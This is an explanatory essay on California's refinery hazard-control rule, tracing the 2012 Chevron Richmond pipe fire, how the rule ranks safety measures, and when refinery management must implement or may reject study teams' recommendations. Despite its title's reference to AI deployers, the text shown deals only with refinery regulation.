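# California's refinery hazard-control rule and an equivalent duty for AI deployers

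## The Richmond refinery fire and the rule that followed

California's refinery rule, section 5189.1 of title 8 of the California Code of Regulations, is a worker-safety regulation that applies only to petroleum refineries. It took effect on 1 October 2017. A refinery must look for ways to remove a hazard before relying on safeguards against it, and must give a written reason for rejecting any resulting recommendation from its own study team. The rule grew out of a single accident, a pipe rupture and fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, north-east of San Francisco, on 6 August 2012.

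### Processes, hazards and risks

A refinery separates crude oil into gasoline, diesel, jet fuel and other products. At Richmond the work starts in the crude unit, where hot oil enters a column that sorts it by boiling point into several streams, and each stream leaves through its own pipe for further treatment. Regulators call such an arrangement a process, and they use the word broadly. In the California Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's *Initial Statement of Reasons* for the 2016 proposal, even a cooling tower falls under the rule if its failure could affect the process it serves. (That body, the Standards Board for short, adopts the state's workplace safety rules.)

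Hazard and risk mean different things in chemical safety. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board is a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents and recommends changes, though it cannot impose them. Its final report on the fire, *Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2015), defines a hazard as a "situation with the potential for harm" and risk as a function of how bad the harm would be and how likely it is. Oil hot enough to ignite when it meets air is a hazard whatever pipe it runs through. More frequent inspection lowers the risk by making a leak less likely, but the hazard remains because the oil is just as hot.

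Process safety management means the systems a plant uses to prevent fires, explosions and toxic releases, rather than everyday injuries such as falls. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration issued a national standard for it in February 1992, and California then adopted substantially the same standard. California's standard covered about 1,500 facilities, including the refineries until 2017.

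Much of the system depends on the process hazard analysis, a structured study of how a process could fail. Tia, Waytashek and Kazarians describe the common method in *Integration of Damage Mechanism Review with Process Hazard Analyses*. A facilitator and people from engineering, operations, maintenance and management divide the plant into sections. For each section, they state what the designers intended and ask how the equipment could depart from that. For instance, a distillation tower should hold a certain level of liquid. If it overfills, liquid may enter the vapour lines and cause problems downstream; if the level drops too far, the pumps may be damaged. The team traces causes and consequences, decides whether the existing protections are good enough and recommends more where they are not. The study misses any failure that nobody on the team thinks of.

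### The fire

At about 3:50 p.m., an operator on his rounds found a puddle of diesel-like liquid on the concrete under the crude unit. The liquid was dripping from an insulated pipe 14 feet up. The 8-inch pipe carried light gas oil from the unit's distillation column at close to 640°F, and the operator could see no way to isolate it from the rest of the process. His supervisors judged the leak serious but too small to justify a shutdown.

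Around 40 employees gathered there over the next two and a half hours. Inspectors told them that corrosion was thinning the pipe, but that recent measurements indicated the wall was thick enough to last until the next planned maintenance shutdown, in 2016. So the group suspected local damage and considered clamping the pipe. Firefighters climbed a scaffold and began stripping the metal sheathing from the insulation to find the hole. Oil-soaked insulation caught fire a few feet from them. Their colleagues put it out, and the crew kept removing insulation with fire hoses until oil was spraying from the pipe. Managers decided only then to shut the unit down, which takes hours.

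A cloud of hot vapour engulfed 19 employees and ignited about two minutes later. Eighteen escaped just before it ignited, several by crawling along their hoses because they could not see. The other, a firefighter in a fire engine, walked out through the flames in his protective gear. Six employees suffered minor injuries.

The smoke did more harm outside the refinery. Authorities told people in Richmond, San Pablo and North Richmond to stay indoors until 11:12 that night, and over the following weeks roughly 15,000 people sought medical treatment for breathing problems, chest pain, sore throats and headaches. Local hospitals admitted about 20 of them. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board wrote in its press notice, *CSB Board Approves Chevron Refinery Final Report with a Unanimous Vote* (2015), that the fire had sent more than 15,000 residents to hospital. The report itself is worded more carefully,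 and the number of admissions is probably the better guide to serious illness.

### What Chevron's own staff had recommended

The pipe failed from sulfidation corrosion, in which sulfur compounds in hot oil react with the iron in steel and thin the pipe wall. Carbon steel with very little silicon can corrode up to 16 times faster than carbon steel with more, and the specification for this pipe set no minimum silicon content. The 52-inch piece that burst contained 0.01 percent silicon, while the elbow next to it contained 0.16 percent and had thinned far less. The wall was originally about a third of an inch thick. Near the rupture, it averaged about 40 percent thinner than a dime, according to Claims Journal's *U.S. Board Tells Chevron to Check Refineries for Damage* (2013).

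Chevron measured the pipe throughout, at fixed points that eventually numbered 19. For years most of these points were on elbows and fittings, which tend to be high in silicon, and none was ever on the piece that failed.

Some people inside the company understood the problem very well. ISHN, a safety trade magazine, counted at least six of their recommendations in the Chemical Safety Board's draft findings: one each in 2002, 2006, 2007 and 2009, and two in 2011. The final report gives enough detail to trace what happened to most of them.

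| When | What staff recommended | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | A study of corrosion rates called for more inspection. The unit's inspector then measured the 52-inch piece, found about a third of the wall gone and asked for better steel at the 2007 turnaround. | Planners refused. The measurement survived only as a note, and nobody measured that piece again. |
| 2006 | A team of specialists asked for continuous monitoring of the whole line with experimental probes. | The unit's manager approved. Chevron fitted probes to a small part of the line, they proved unreliable, and no full manual inspection replaced them. |
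| 2009 | Chevron's central metallurgists recommended inspecting every component of such pipes. | The refinery's reliability staff saw the work as important but unfunded, and did not do it on this line. |
| Before the 2011 turnaround | The refinery's materials group asked to replace the line with steel containing 9 percent chromium. A separate review also recommended a chromium steel. | Planners refused both. |
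| March 2012 | A corporate reliability expert found that the refinery was not following the 2009 advice. | He told inspection staff but did not meet the senior managers who could have acted. |

The planners do not appear to have been reckless. They worked from written criteria, which admitted a job to the turnaround if data showed that the equipment would not last until a set date. The data came from the slow-corroding elbows, so the job did not qualify. Requests to inspect every component failed the same test, although the inspections were meant to produce the missing data. Staff could have appealed informally to the unit's manager but never did. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board said it could not tell whether an appeal would have succeeded. After the fire, Chevron inspected 4,600 components in the crude unit and found four more that were corroding faster than their neighbours.

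The process hazard analysis also missed the problem. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found in a later summary that the analysis never listed corrosion as a possible cause of a leak in this pipe, because Chevron relied on what team members happened to know. The metallurgists who knew about the corrosion took no part in the refinery's hazard analyses.

### "To the greatest extent feasible"

The Board asked for better inspection as part of its response. But inspection depends on people looking in the right place, which is why safety engineers put it among the weaker controls, and inspectors at Richmond had looked in the wrong place for years. Chromium steel would have made the choice of where to inspect much less important. At the temperature of this line, carbon steel corrodes about nine times faster than steel with 9 percent chromium, and it has large, hidden differences from one piece to the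 next that chromium steel does not have. With chromium steel, the usual few measuring points would have been enough. The Board concluded that this steel could have prevented the rupture, and called the failure to use it a missed opportunity for inherently safer design, which means changing the process to remove or reduce a hazard instead of adding protection around it.

That label is somewhat debatable. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, the industry body whose definitions the Board used, accepts that one could class tougher equipment as an added safeguard. Hot oil would still have run through the new pipe. The better steel removes a narrower hazard, unseen thin spots in the pipe.

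In its interim report of April 2013, the Board asked the city of Richmond, Contra Costa County and the state to make refineries document that they had looked for inherently safer options. Refineries would also have to follow the hierarchy of controls, a ranking of safety measures from most to least effective, "to the greatest extent feasible". Chevron's experts had proposed the better option several times, but the company had no obligation to adopt it when it could. Under the turnaround criteria, anyone who wanted safer pipe had to prove that the old pipe would fail, whereas a duty to go as far as is feasible shifts the burden of proof to whoever wants to keep the old pipe.

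In a second, more ambitious report in October 2014, the Board recommended a system of regulation that would require refiners to show they had reduced the risk of a major accident to as low as reasonably practicable. That test is based on risk, while the rule California later proposed focuses more on hazards. The California Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board called the rule's approach "hazard-based" because it puts inherent safety ahead of added safeguards.

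### From recommendation to rule

California had meanwhile begun its own review. In 2014, the Governor's Interagency Working Group on Refinery Safety published a report calling for a task force to coordinate changes to the state's two sets of accident-prevention rules, strengthen enforcement and improve emergency response. The California Environmental Protection Agency (CalEPA) had already formed the task force in August 2013. To address the gap in Chevron's hazard analysis, the group also recommended, in a passage that Tia and colleagues reproduce, that refineries review every known way their equipment can degrade, pass the results to the hazard analysis teams and put a corrosion engineer or similar expert on those teams.

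California's Division of Occupational Safety and Health (Cal/OSHA) drafted the refinery rule, and the Standards Board set a public hearing for 15 September 2016. The draft went well beyond corrosion, adding a hierarchy of hazard controls analysis, in which a team works through the ranked measures for a given hazard. It also added requirements on staffing and fatigue, safety culture, root cause investigation and front-line worker involvement.

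A companion rule in title 19 went through rulemaking at the same time. It is Program 4 of the California Accidental Release Prevention program, and it protects the surrounding public and the environment. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) held a hearing on the rule in August 2016 and revised the text the following February. According to Cal OES's *Final Statement of Reasons*, one revision added the ranking of controls to the definitions so that refineries would "evaluate and implement the most effective approaches".

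The Standards Board adopted the refinery rule on 18 May 2017. The California Department of Industrial Relations' announcement, *Landmark Workplace Safety and Health Regulation Approved* (2017), reported significant safety improvements at refineries that had already taken up some of these practices, but gave no figures. The rule took effect on 1 October, after a legal review by the state's Office of Administrative Law.

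Different agencies amend and enforce the two rules. Only the Standards Board can adopt or amend the refinery rule, and Cal/OSHA enforces it through a unit that specialises in process safety. Before 2012 that unit made two or three planned refinery inspections a year, each taking one investigator about 80 hours. By 2017 it had grown from 10 staff to 24. Cal/OSHA also brought its own case against Chevron over the fire and settled it in 2017. CalEPA now has the authority to amend the companion rule, and local agencies certified by the state enforce it.

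The Standards Board counted 12 refineries in California in 2016. The California Department of Industrial Relations counted 11 in its 2025 *Initial Statement of Reasons* for amendments that followed an industry lawsuit. The 2016 and 2025 documents both put combined throughput at about two million barrels of crude a day, so the later throughput figure may be a carry-over.

The rule's central duty applies when a process hazard analysis identifies a scenario that could lead to a major incident. The refinery must have a team analyse the possible ways of controlling the hazard and write recommendations in ranked order, from measures that eliminate the hazard down to written procedures. The refinery must then carry out each recommendation unless it shows in writing that the recommendation is mistaken, irrelevant to process safety or infeasible. It may not call a recommendation infeasible because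 of cost alone.

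## How the rule ranks safety measures

A refinery's team bases its recommendations on a fixed ranking of safety measures. The full text of the rule, the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries*, defines five ranks and gives an example of each.

| Rank, from most to least effective | What belongs there | The rule's example |
|---|---|---|
| First order inherent safety | A measure that eliminates a hazard, usually by changing the chemistry | Replacing a toxic chemical with a non-toxic one that does the same job |
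| Second order inherent safety | A measure that makes a hazard less severe or a release less likely, without add-on safety devices | Redesigning a hot, high-pressure system to run at ambient temperature and pressure |
| Passive safeguard | A design feature that makes a hazard less frequent or less harmful without any device having to act | A dike around a tank of flammable liquid |
| Active safeguard | Controls, alarms and other systems that detect a problem and respond to it | A high-level switch that shuts off a pump |
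| Procedural safeguard | Policies, operating procedures, training, checks and emergency response | Procedures for welding and other work that makes sparks |

When the California Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board proposed the rule, it illustrated the safeguards with a tank that could burst under too much pressure. A refinery could make the tank wall thick enough for the highest pressure the system can reach, which is a passive safeguard. It could fit pressure relief devices, which are active, or tell employees to lower the pressure when an alarm goes off, which is procedural. The wall works with nobody there, but the relief device has to open, and the procedure needs a working alarm and someone who hears it in time. With any of these safeguards, the process can still build up the same pressure. A second order measure would change the process itself, for example by running it at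 a lower pressure.

### Why inherent safety ranks highest

Under the rule, a process is inherently safer only if the reduction in hazard is "permanent and inseparable from the material or operation". If a refinery replaces a corrosive chemical with a harmless one, its staff do not have to maintain, test or remember anything afterwards to protect workers from burns. A safeguard interrupts a chain of events, or limits the damage, after an initiating cause such as a mechanical failure or an operator's mistake, so protection depends on the safeguard working when it is needed.

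Procedures rank lowest because they rely on people doing the right thing every time. For example, on 2 April 2010 a heat exchanger burst at Tesoro's refinery in Anacortes, Washington, and the fire killed seven workers. Hydrogen had seeped into the hot carbon steel and reacted with the carbon to form methane, which cannot get out and cracks the metal from within. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Tesoro Anacortes Refinery Investigation Report* (2014) places two defences against this damage low on the hierarchy. One is heat-treating the welds, which makes the steel modestly more resistant, but workers do this by hand and can get the temperature, timing or cooling rate wrong. The other is inspection, which can find the damage only after it has begun. Early cracks are hard to detect and few inspectors have the skill, and by the time cracks are big enough to spot easily, the vessel is already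 more likely to fail.

The rule ranks measures by type. It treats first order measures as the most effective and procedural ones as the least, so a team cannot rank an alarm above a redesign by arguing that the alarm is very reliable. The refinery accounts for reliability in a separate study, the safeguard protection analysis, where it uses failure-rate data to estimate how much each safeguard lowers the risk of a given accident.

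A fixed order gives inspectors something definite to check, but it is slightly more rigid than the engineering supports. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Status Change Summary* on a recommendation to the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency describes inherently safer technology as the most preferred precaution and "often" the most effective. In its Anacortes report, the board also cautioned that a technology is inherently safer only by comparison with another one and for a particular hazard, so a technology that is safer against one risk may be no better against another.

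### When a refinery must do the analysis

Refineries must conduct a hierarchy of hazard controls analysis for every existing process, even if nothing has gone wrong with it. They had to complete half of these analyses by October 2020 and the rest by October 2022, and they must update each one at least every five years. The team reviews the process hazard analysis and may follow the same timetable, but it must conduct the hazard controls analysis as a separate study.

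Some events require an analysis outside that cycle. The most common is probably a process hazard analysis in which the team makes recommendations about a scenario that could lead to a major incident. A major incident is a fire, explosion or release that could cause death or serious physical harm, so a fire that hurt nobody can qualify. Recommendations from a major incident investigation also require the analysis.

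Refineries must do a hierarchy of hazard controls analysis for new processes and units while engineers are still designing them, and must carry out or otherwise resolve its recommendations before start-up. Building in inherent safety at that stage is simpler, cheaper and more effective than adding it to a running plant, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Interim Investigation Report* (2013). Before the rule, Chevron had to look for inherently safer designs only in its process hazard analyses and when it built new processes.

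The rule added major changes. A change is major if it brings in a new process, new equipment or a new hazardous material, takes operations outside their established safe limits, or otherwise creates or worsens a hazard. If a refinery wants to introduce a more acidic chemical, for instance, the California Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board expects it to look for inherently safer options first.

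Replacing equipment with something that meets the same design specification does not count as a change. That is sensible for the Standards Board's example, a corroded gate valve, but less so for the Richmond line, where Chevron replaced part of the thinning carbon steel with more carbon steel in 2011. A refinery that did the same today would probably not trigger an analysis, and could wait until the next five-year update to consider better steel.

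### How the team works

The team needs expertise in engineering and operations, a member who knows the method of analysis, and at least one operating employee who currently works on the process and has experience specific to it. The operating employee requirement is a little stricter than the one for a process hazard analysis, which also accepts someone who trains others in the unit. A union may choose which employees take part. Employees may see everything the refinery has collected under the rule, including trade secrets, but the refinery can require them to sign a confidentiality agreement.

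The team does not have to include specialists in corrosion, process chemistry or control systems. It consults them "as necessary", and a team that does not suspect corrosion may not see the need. The rule partly makes up for this with a damage mechanism review, the separate study of equipment damage that the Governor's working group had asked for. The team for that review must include experts in such damage.

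The team first gathers data on the risks and prioritises them. For each hazard, it must then identify, analyse and document "all inherent safety measures and safeguards", starting with the highest-ranked measures. The team does not consider feasibility at this stage, so it must document a non-toxic substitute even if it expects to reject it.

Chevron's 2009 hazard analysis of the Richmond crude unit shows what can happen without such a list. The team used a Contra Costa County checklist that included the question "Use corrosion resistant material?" It replied that the piping had a conservative wall thickness and an appropriate allowance for corrosion, and did not discuss other materials. On substituting less hazardous raw materials, it wrote that those in use were "of minimal hazard". The team made three recommendations, all beginning with "consider" and none about corrosion. The U.S. Chemical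 Safety Board called this a "check-the-box" exercise. A team could still treat the analysis as a formality under the present rule, but it would have to leave known measures out of a document that Cal/OSHA can demand to see.

The team must also document publicly available information on measures that refineries and related industries have "achieved in practice", as well as measures that a federal, state or local California agency has required or recommended in a regulation or report. This makes it harder to dismiss a measure as untried when a competitor has used it for years.

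The search covers only public information, though, and refineries do not publish everything they do. Chevron's refinery at El Segundo, near Los Angeles, has a crude unit nearly identical to Richmond's. Chevron told investigators that it had installed stainless steel in part of the equivalent line there in 2001, but the date was a verbal estimate because nobody had reviewed or documented the change. Another company's team could hardly have known about the change until the U.S. Chemical Safety Board published it. Accident reports are therefore useful to these teams both as a record of what other plants have done and as a source of agency recommendations.

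### What the team must recommend

The standard for recommendations changes partway down the ranking. The team must eliminate hazards "to the greatest extent feasible" with first order measures, then reduce any remaining hazards "to the greatest extent feasible" with second order measures. It then turns to passive, active and procedural safeguards, in that order, but these need only "effectively reduce" the remaining risks. The rule defines "feasible" with a list of factors, including economic ones, but leaves "effectively" undefined.

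A team must keep recommending inherent measures until no more are feasible, even if the process already seems safe enough. It can stop recommending safeguards once they have effectively reduced the risk, so it does not have to recommend every alarm the refinery could install.

The wording also changes from hazards for inherent measures to risks for safeguards. Inherent measures must address the hot oil itself or the conditions it runs under, while safeguards address how likely the oil is to escape and how much harm it would do. The word "remaining" means that the ranks build on one another. A team that recommends a lower operating pressure still has to ask what danger is left and which safeguards would reduce it.

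Because procedures and alarms depend on people, the refinery must also include a written analysis of human factors where they are relevant. The analysis covers factors such as staffing levels, fatigue, task complexity and the time available.

The team must complete a report within 90 calendar days of developing its recommendations. The report describes the team's composition and experience, its method, and each hazard and measure it analysed, and gives the reasons for the measures it recommends. The 90-day limit does not apply to the study itself, which the refinery need only conduct "in a timely manner" when an accident or a hazard analysis has prompted it.

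When a refinery records its reasons for choosing a safety measure, others can check the choice later. After a pipe failed in the Richmond crude unit in 2007, Chevron installed a more corrosion-resistant metal but did not document a comparison of the options. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board said this omission made it impossible to analyse whether the metal was the best inherently safer solution. Under the rule, a refinery must keep each hazard-control report for the life of the process.

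### A corroding pipe, rank by rank

The California Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board illustrated the ranking with sulfidation, the kind of corrosion that caused the Richmond fire. Most American refineries could face the same problem. Nearly all crude oil contains sulfur, and more than 95 percent of the 144 U.S. refineries operating at the time of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's final report were built before 1985, when manufacturers still sold carbon steel pipe with very little silicon.

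For the first order measure, the Standards Board suggested replacing the hazardous material in the pipe with a non-hazardous one. In a crude unit, that would mean not refining oil, so the team can't realistically recommend the option, though it still has to record it.

The second order measure is to change the process conditions so that the corrosion is less intense or less likely. The corrosion rate depends on the temperature, the flow, and the amount and type of sulfur, so a refinery could run the line cooler or buy crude with less sulfur. In 2002, a Chevron inspector put the upper limit for carbon steel on the Richmond line at 550°F, while the hottest part was running at 650°F. A column that sorts oil by boiling point probably cannot deliver the same product 100 degrees cooler. But some reduction may have been possible, since a Chevron study that year found that the line's operating temperature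 had risen.

Under the present rule, that increase in the line's temperature would be a major change if it worsened an existing hazard, and the refinery would need to do an analysis before going ahead. Chevron's own corrosion manual, quoted by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, warned that such increases "can creep up over time and multiply corrosion rates". A gradual increase is harder to catch than a single decision because there may be no obvious moment when anyone proposes a change.

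In the Standards Board's example, the passive safeguard is a welded patch over each thinning section of pipe. Once in place, a patch needs nobody to operate it, but someone has to find the thin section first. The active safeguard is automated probes that monitor the corrosion continuously. Chevron had a poor experience with probes at Richmond. Probes also only give warning, so someone still has to repair the pipe or shut the unit down.

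The procedural safeguard is to measure the pipe's thickness routinely, which is difficult. Pipes in this service are so hot that crews commonly wait until the line is shut down and cool to measure every component. They have to remove the insulation and locate the welds. To find the silicon content without manufacturing records, they generally have to scrape metal from each component and send it to a laboratory, because many portable analysers cannot measure silicon adequately.

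The patches show a weakness in the ranking. They rank two places above inspection, but on this pipe their effectiveness depends on the quality of the inspection the crew uses to decide where to put them. A team that looks only at a measure's rank could easily overlook this dependence.

### Where better steel belongs

The Standards Board's example leaves out the measure that Chevron's staff had repeatedly requested, a switch to steel with more chromium. Engineers could reasonably disagree about where that switch belongs in the ranking.

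In its interim Richmond report, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board called a better metal potentially "a high ranking, inherently safer choice" for this corrosion, because it may make the corrosion less severe and a failure less likely. The Board's *Status Change Summary* (2018), which closed one of its recommendations to California, again linked the better metal to inherently safer technology. Making corrosion less severe or a failure less likely sounds like a second-order measure under the rule, though the interim report came out four years before the rule took effect and did not use its first and second orders.

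The U.S. Chemical Safety Board used stronger language about Anacortes, writing that better steel "can eliminate the potential" for hydrogen damage. It also quoted industry guidance that several chromium alloys are not susceptible under normal refinery conditions. A first-order measure must eliminate the hazard, so whether the steel qualifies depends on how the team words the hazard. A resistant steel eliminates the hazard of hydrogen attack on the metal, but no steel can eliminate the hazard of hot, flammable liquid under pressure.

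The rule allows some room for the narrower wording of the hazard. It defines a process safety hazard as any hazard of a process that could cause a major incident, death or serious physical harm. The California Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board gave a badly designed sampling station as an example, so a fault in the equipment can be a hazard. Even so, chromium steel would not count as a first-order measure at Richmond, because it still corrodes in hot sulfur service, only more slowly.

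The rule also gives some support to the view, which the Center for Chemical Process Safety accepts, that tougher equipment is an added safeguard. The Standards Board classed a thicker tank wall as passive, a rank that includes equipment design features that reduce how often a hazard arises without any device having to act. Chromium steel fits that description, and it also fits that of a second order measure, which makes a release less likely without an add-on device.

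Chromium steel seems to fit better as a second-order measure than as a passive one. The rule defines a safeguard as something that works after an initiating cause. A thick tank wall does so because it holds back pressure that has already risen too far, whereas chromium steel slows the damage before anything has failed. A welded patch also goes on before the pipe leaks, but it is an add-on, which helps to explain why the Standards Board called it passive. Still, this distinction is not obvious from the definitions, and a refinery could defend classifying the steel as passive.

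If chromium steel is a second order measure, the team must recommend it wherever it is feasible. If it is a passive safeguard, the team need only reduce the remaining risk effectively. A team that trusted its thickness readings might then decide, much as Chevron's planners did, that the existing wall and regular inspection were enough.

A refinery that put the better steel in the wrong rank could still have to install it because of the damage mechanism review. The review team must determine whether the materials suit their use and resist the damage they are likely to face, and management must act on the team's recommendations under the same conditions. The California Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board used the replacement of carbon steel with chromium steel to explain this review.

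The ranking doesn't determine which steel to install, either. After the fire, Chevron rebuilt the Richmond line with 9 percent chromium steel. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board suggested that a full review might have found stainless steel inherently safer against sulfur corrosion. The refinery objected that chlorides can crack stainless steel. At El Segundo, Chevron uses stainless steel downstream of the pumps and 9 percent chromium steel upstream of them. Both metals would normally fall into the same rank, so a team has to weigh the risk of corrosion against the risk of cracking for each pipe, a comparison Chevron did not document when it rebuilt the Richmond unit.

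## The duty to implement and the grounds for refusal

A study team makes recommendations, and the refinery's management decides whether to accept, change or reject them. Under subsection (x) of the rule, headed "Implementation", management can accept a recommendation without giving a reason, but to change or reject one it must demonstrate in writing that the case meets one of a few conditions.

The subsection covers recommendations from six kinds of study: process hazard analyses, safeguard protection analyses, damage mechanism reviews, hierarchy of hazard controls analyses, incident investigations, and the compliance audits refineries must do every three years. If a recommendation from a process hazard analysis concerns a possible major incident, a hazard controls team studies it before it goes to management, so a proposal for an alarm may reach management as a proposal for a redesign.

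Advice from anywhere else does not bind management in this way. At Richmond, most of the warnings came from inspectors, metallurgists and reliability staff working outside any such study. Today a damage mechanism review team would have to examine the process's inspection history and the industry's experience with it, so it should come across such warnings. But nobody has to act on an engineer's request for better steel until one of the six teams adopts it.

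Staffing decisions are also outside the subsection. Before a refinery cuts staffing for more than 90 days, a team must assess the change and write down its findings and recommendations. The refinery manager then certifies that the assessment is accurate and that the change meets the rule's requirements. Management does not have to follow the team's recommendations or show that they are infeasible.

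### Three grounds for rejection

Management may reject a recommendation if the analysis behind it contains material factual errors. The California Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board described such an error as a mistake of fact that changes the foundation or essential meaning of the recommendation. Its example was a damage mechanism review that relied on inaccurate data about the metal or on outdated operating conditions. A typing error in a table would not qualify, and presumably a disagreement about how cautious to be would not either.

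Chevron's planners turned down better steel at Richmond because they had no proof that the pipe would fail. Lack of proof is not an error in the analysis, so they would need a different reason now. They might well have thought they had one, because a planner who trusted the misleading thickness readings could have claimed in good faith that the team's corrosion rates were wrong. He would have had to send that claim to the team in writing, and someone there who knew about silicon content might have asked which components the readings came from.

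Management may also reject a recommendation that is not relevant to process safety. The Standards Board gave the hypothetical example of a team that wants to cool a control room by replacing its evaporative cooler with central air conditioning. The example is slightly awkward, since tired or uncomfortable operators make mistakes, and the rule elsewhere requires refineries to study fatigue and the physical challenges of the work environment for that reason. A team that had linked the heat to missed alarms could reasonably say that its recommendation was relevant to process safety.

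The remaining ground for refusal is that the recommendation is infeasible, and management may not base that judgement solely on cost. Most arguments about the rule have been over what "infeasible" means.

The list of grounds for refusal does not include a claim that the recommendation is unnecessary. Management cannot reject a redesign by arguing that an accident is unlikely or that the existing alarms are good enough, which are probably the most natural objections for a manager to raise. The team can consider those objections earlier, when it decides how many safeguards to recommend.

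### Swapping one measure for another

Management can sometimes substitute a different measure instead of rejecting a recommendation. It must demonstrate in writing that the alternative provides "an equivalent or higher order of inherent safety". If the recommendation was for a safeguard, the alternative must protect at least as effectively.

Suppose a team recommends 9 percent chromium steel for a corroding line, and management prefers stainless steel. If both count as second-order measures, management can make the switch. It could use corrosion probes instead only after showing that better steel was infeasible, because probes are a safeguard and provide no inherent safety.

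Here, cost alone can justify choosing an alternative that meets the standard, because management does not need to show that the original recommendation was infeasible. That seems sensible, since the purpose of the duty is to remove or reduce the hazard, and a refinery that finds a less expensive way to do so has fulfilled the duty.

There is some doubt about whether management must compare measures by their rank or by how much protection they give. In its 2016 explanation, the Standards Board wrote of an equivalent or higher "level" of inherent safety and said that less protective solutions should not replace more protective ones. The adopted rule uses "order", which suggests rank. Two second-order measures rank equally even if one lowers the pressure by half and the other by a tenth. An inspector would probably object to replacing the bigger reduction with the smaller one, but a refinery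 could argue that the wording allows it.

For safeguards, the test is effectiveness, which raises the opposite problem. A refinery might have failure-rate data showing that an automatic shut-off works as well as the dike its team recommended. The dike ranks higher, and the rule describes its ranking as running from most to least effective, so on one reading a shut-off can never be equally effective. On another reading, the refinery may use the data from its safeguard protection analysis to show that it is. The rule does not settle which reading is correct, and the second would give management more freedom than the team had.

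A rejection can also undermine the team's other recommendations. If the team chose its safeguards on the assumption that a line would run at lower pressure, and management then shows that lower pressure is infeasible, the safeguards may be too weak for the actual pressure. Subsection (x) does not expressly require management to return the question to the team. A careful refinery would do so anyway, and team members can raise the problem when they comment on the rejection.

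### Comments, records and the missing approval

Management must tell on-site team members about every recommendation it proposes to change or reject, so that they can comment. It must make the same information available to members who work elsewhere, such as specialists at a company's head office. It then records all written comments and its final decision on each recommendation, and informs the team of that decision.

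The team cannot veto the decision. Management must keep the comments but does not have to answer them, a weaker duty than the rule imposes elsewhere. For example, management must reply in writing within 60 days to an employee's written comments on a compliance audit report. The rule also does not specify who must sign a refusal, although it makes the refinery manager responsible for overall compliance.

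No regulator approves a refusal in advance, and the refinery does not have to send its refusals to Cal/OSHA as it makes them. Cal/OSHA can ask for any document the refinery has produced under the rule, and the Standards Board noted that the agency can do so without opening a formal inspection. But a poorly argued refusal could stand until an inspector happens to ask for the file or an accident prompts someone to review it.

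Advance approval would catch such refusals earlier, but it could also delay the alternative measures that management wanted to install. Cal/OSHA's specialist unit was small even after its expansion, and each refinery may generate recommendations from six kinds of study. The rule relies instead on management knowing that its own engineers and operators will read its reasons for refusing, and that an inspector might.

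### How long a refinery has

Once management accepts a recommendation, it must write a corrective action, name the person responsible and set a completion date. The latest date depends on where the recommendation came from and whether the work requires a shutdown. The text published by the California Department of Industrial Relations sets these limits:

| Corrective action | Time limit |
|---|---|
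| Work that needs no shutdown, from a hazard, safeguard, damage or hazard controls study | 30 months after the study is complete |
| Work from a compliance audit or incident investigation | 18 months after the audit or investigation is complete |
| Work that needs a process shutdown | The first regularly scheduled turnaround after the study is complete |
| Any work addressing a process safety hazard | Prompt correction, either permanently or with interim safeguards until the permanent work is done |

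Suppose a team recommends on 1 March 2027 that a refinery replace a carbon steel line in its crude unit with chromium steel. The team takes the full 90 days it has to finish its report, and the refinery counts the analysis as complete on the last day, 30 May. Management accepts the recommendation, but workers cannot replace the line while hot oil is running through it, so the work is due at the next regular turnaround. If that is in April 2029, the carbon steel stays in service for almost two years after the analysis is complete.

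But because a thinning pipe full of hot oil could cause a major incident, management must protect employees with interim safeguards while the refinery waits. It might measure every component of the line, or fit probes. The rule requires these safeguards to be "sufficient to ensure employee safety and health" but does not specify their rank. The refinery could therefore rely for two years on inspection, which is near the bottom of the ranking, even though its own team wanted a control near the top.

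Suppose the supplier cannot deliver the steel in time. The Standards Board gave almost exactly this case as an example of a justified delay. Management must write down why it is deferring the work, set a new date, and plan how to make both the reason and the date available to affected employees. It must also review the new date under its management of change procedure, which it uses for alterations to the plant, to find out whether waiting adds to the risk. The interim safeguards stay in place.

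After that, the refinery must install the steel "as soon as possible", with no final deadline. If its turnarounds were spaced like those of the Richmond crude unit, a refinery that missed its April 2029 turnaround might not have another until 2033 or 2034. Management could shut the unit down just to install the steel, and "as soon as possible" may require this, but the rule leaves that to be argued case by case. An unplanned shutdown does not count as a turnaround, so an emergency shutdown does not bring the deadline forward.

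If the same team had recommended buying crude oil with less sulfur, the refinery would not need a shutdown and would have until 30 November 2029. Refineries must do some hazard controls analyses "in a timely manner". Cal OES added those words to the companion rule so that refineries would leave time for corrective action, but it set no date. The 30 months start when the analysis is complete, so a refinery that takes a year over the analysis adds a year to the whole schedule.

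After an accident, the schedule is tighter. The investigation team must finish its final report within five months of the incident, and the refinery then has 18 months to complete the resulting work. But some of that work may need a shutdown, and the next turnaround may be four years away. Both the 18-month limit and the turnaround limit cover such work, and the rule does not specify which takes priority. A refinery would presumably wait for the turnaround and document why 18 months was infeasible.

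In 2016 the Standards Board explained that the draft rule let refineries extend the time limits where they were infeasible, except for recommendations from incident investigations. The final rule allows extensions for those recommendations as well.

The ban on cost-only reasons may also be weaker for delays than for refusals. The rule states the ban where it describes how a recommendation can be rejected. Under the provisions on time limits, management must demonstrate that meeting the limit is infeasible, but those provisions do not repeat the ban, and the rule's definition of "feasible" includes economic factors. A refinery that could not refuse a new line because of its price might try to postpone the work for that reason. Cal/OSHA could answer that "feasible" should carry the same limit throughout the subsection. I expect that is the better reading, but the text does not rule out the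 refinery's argument.

### Measures that never become recommendations

All of these protections apply only after the team recommends a measure. The 2017 text requires the hazard controls report to give reasons for the measures the team recommends, but not for those it listed and then left out. A proposed amendment would require reasons for those as well.

The refinery considers feasibility twice. The team must recommend inherent safety measures only "to the greatest extent feasible", so it can leave out a measure it considers infeasible without explaining why. But if management wants to reject a measure the team recommended, it must demonstrate in writing that the measure is infeasible, without relying solely on cost, and invite comments.

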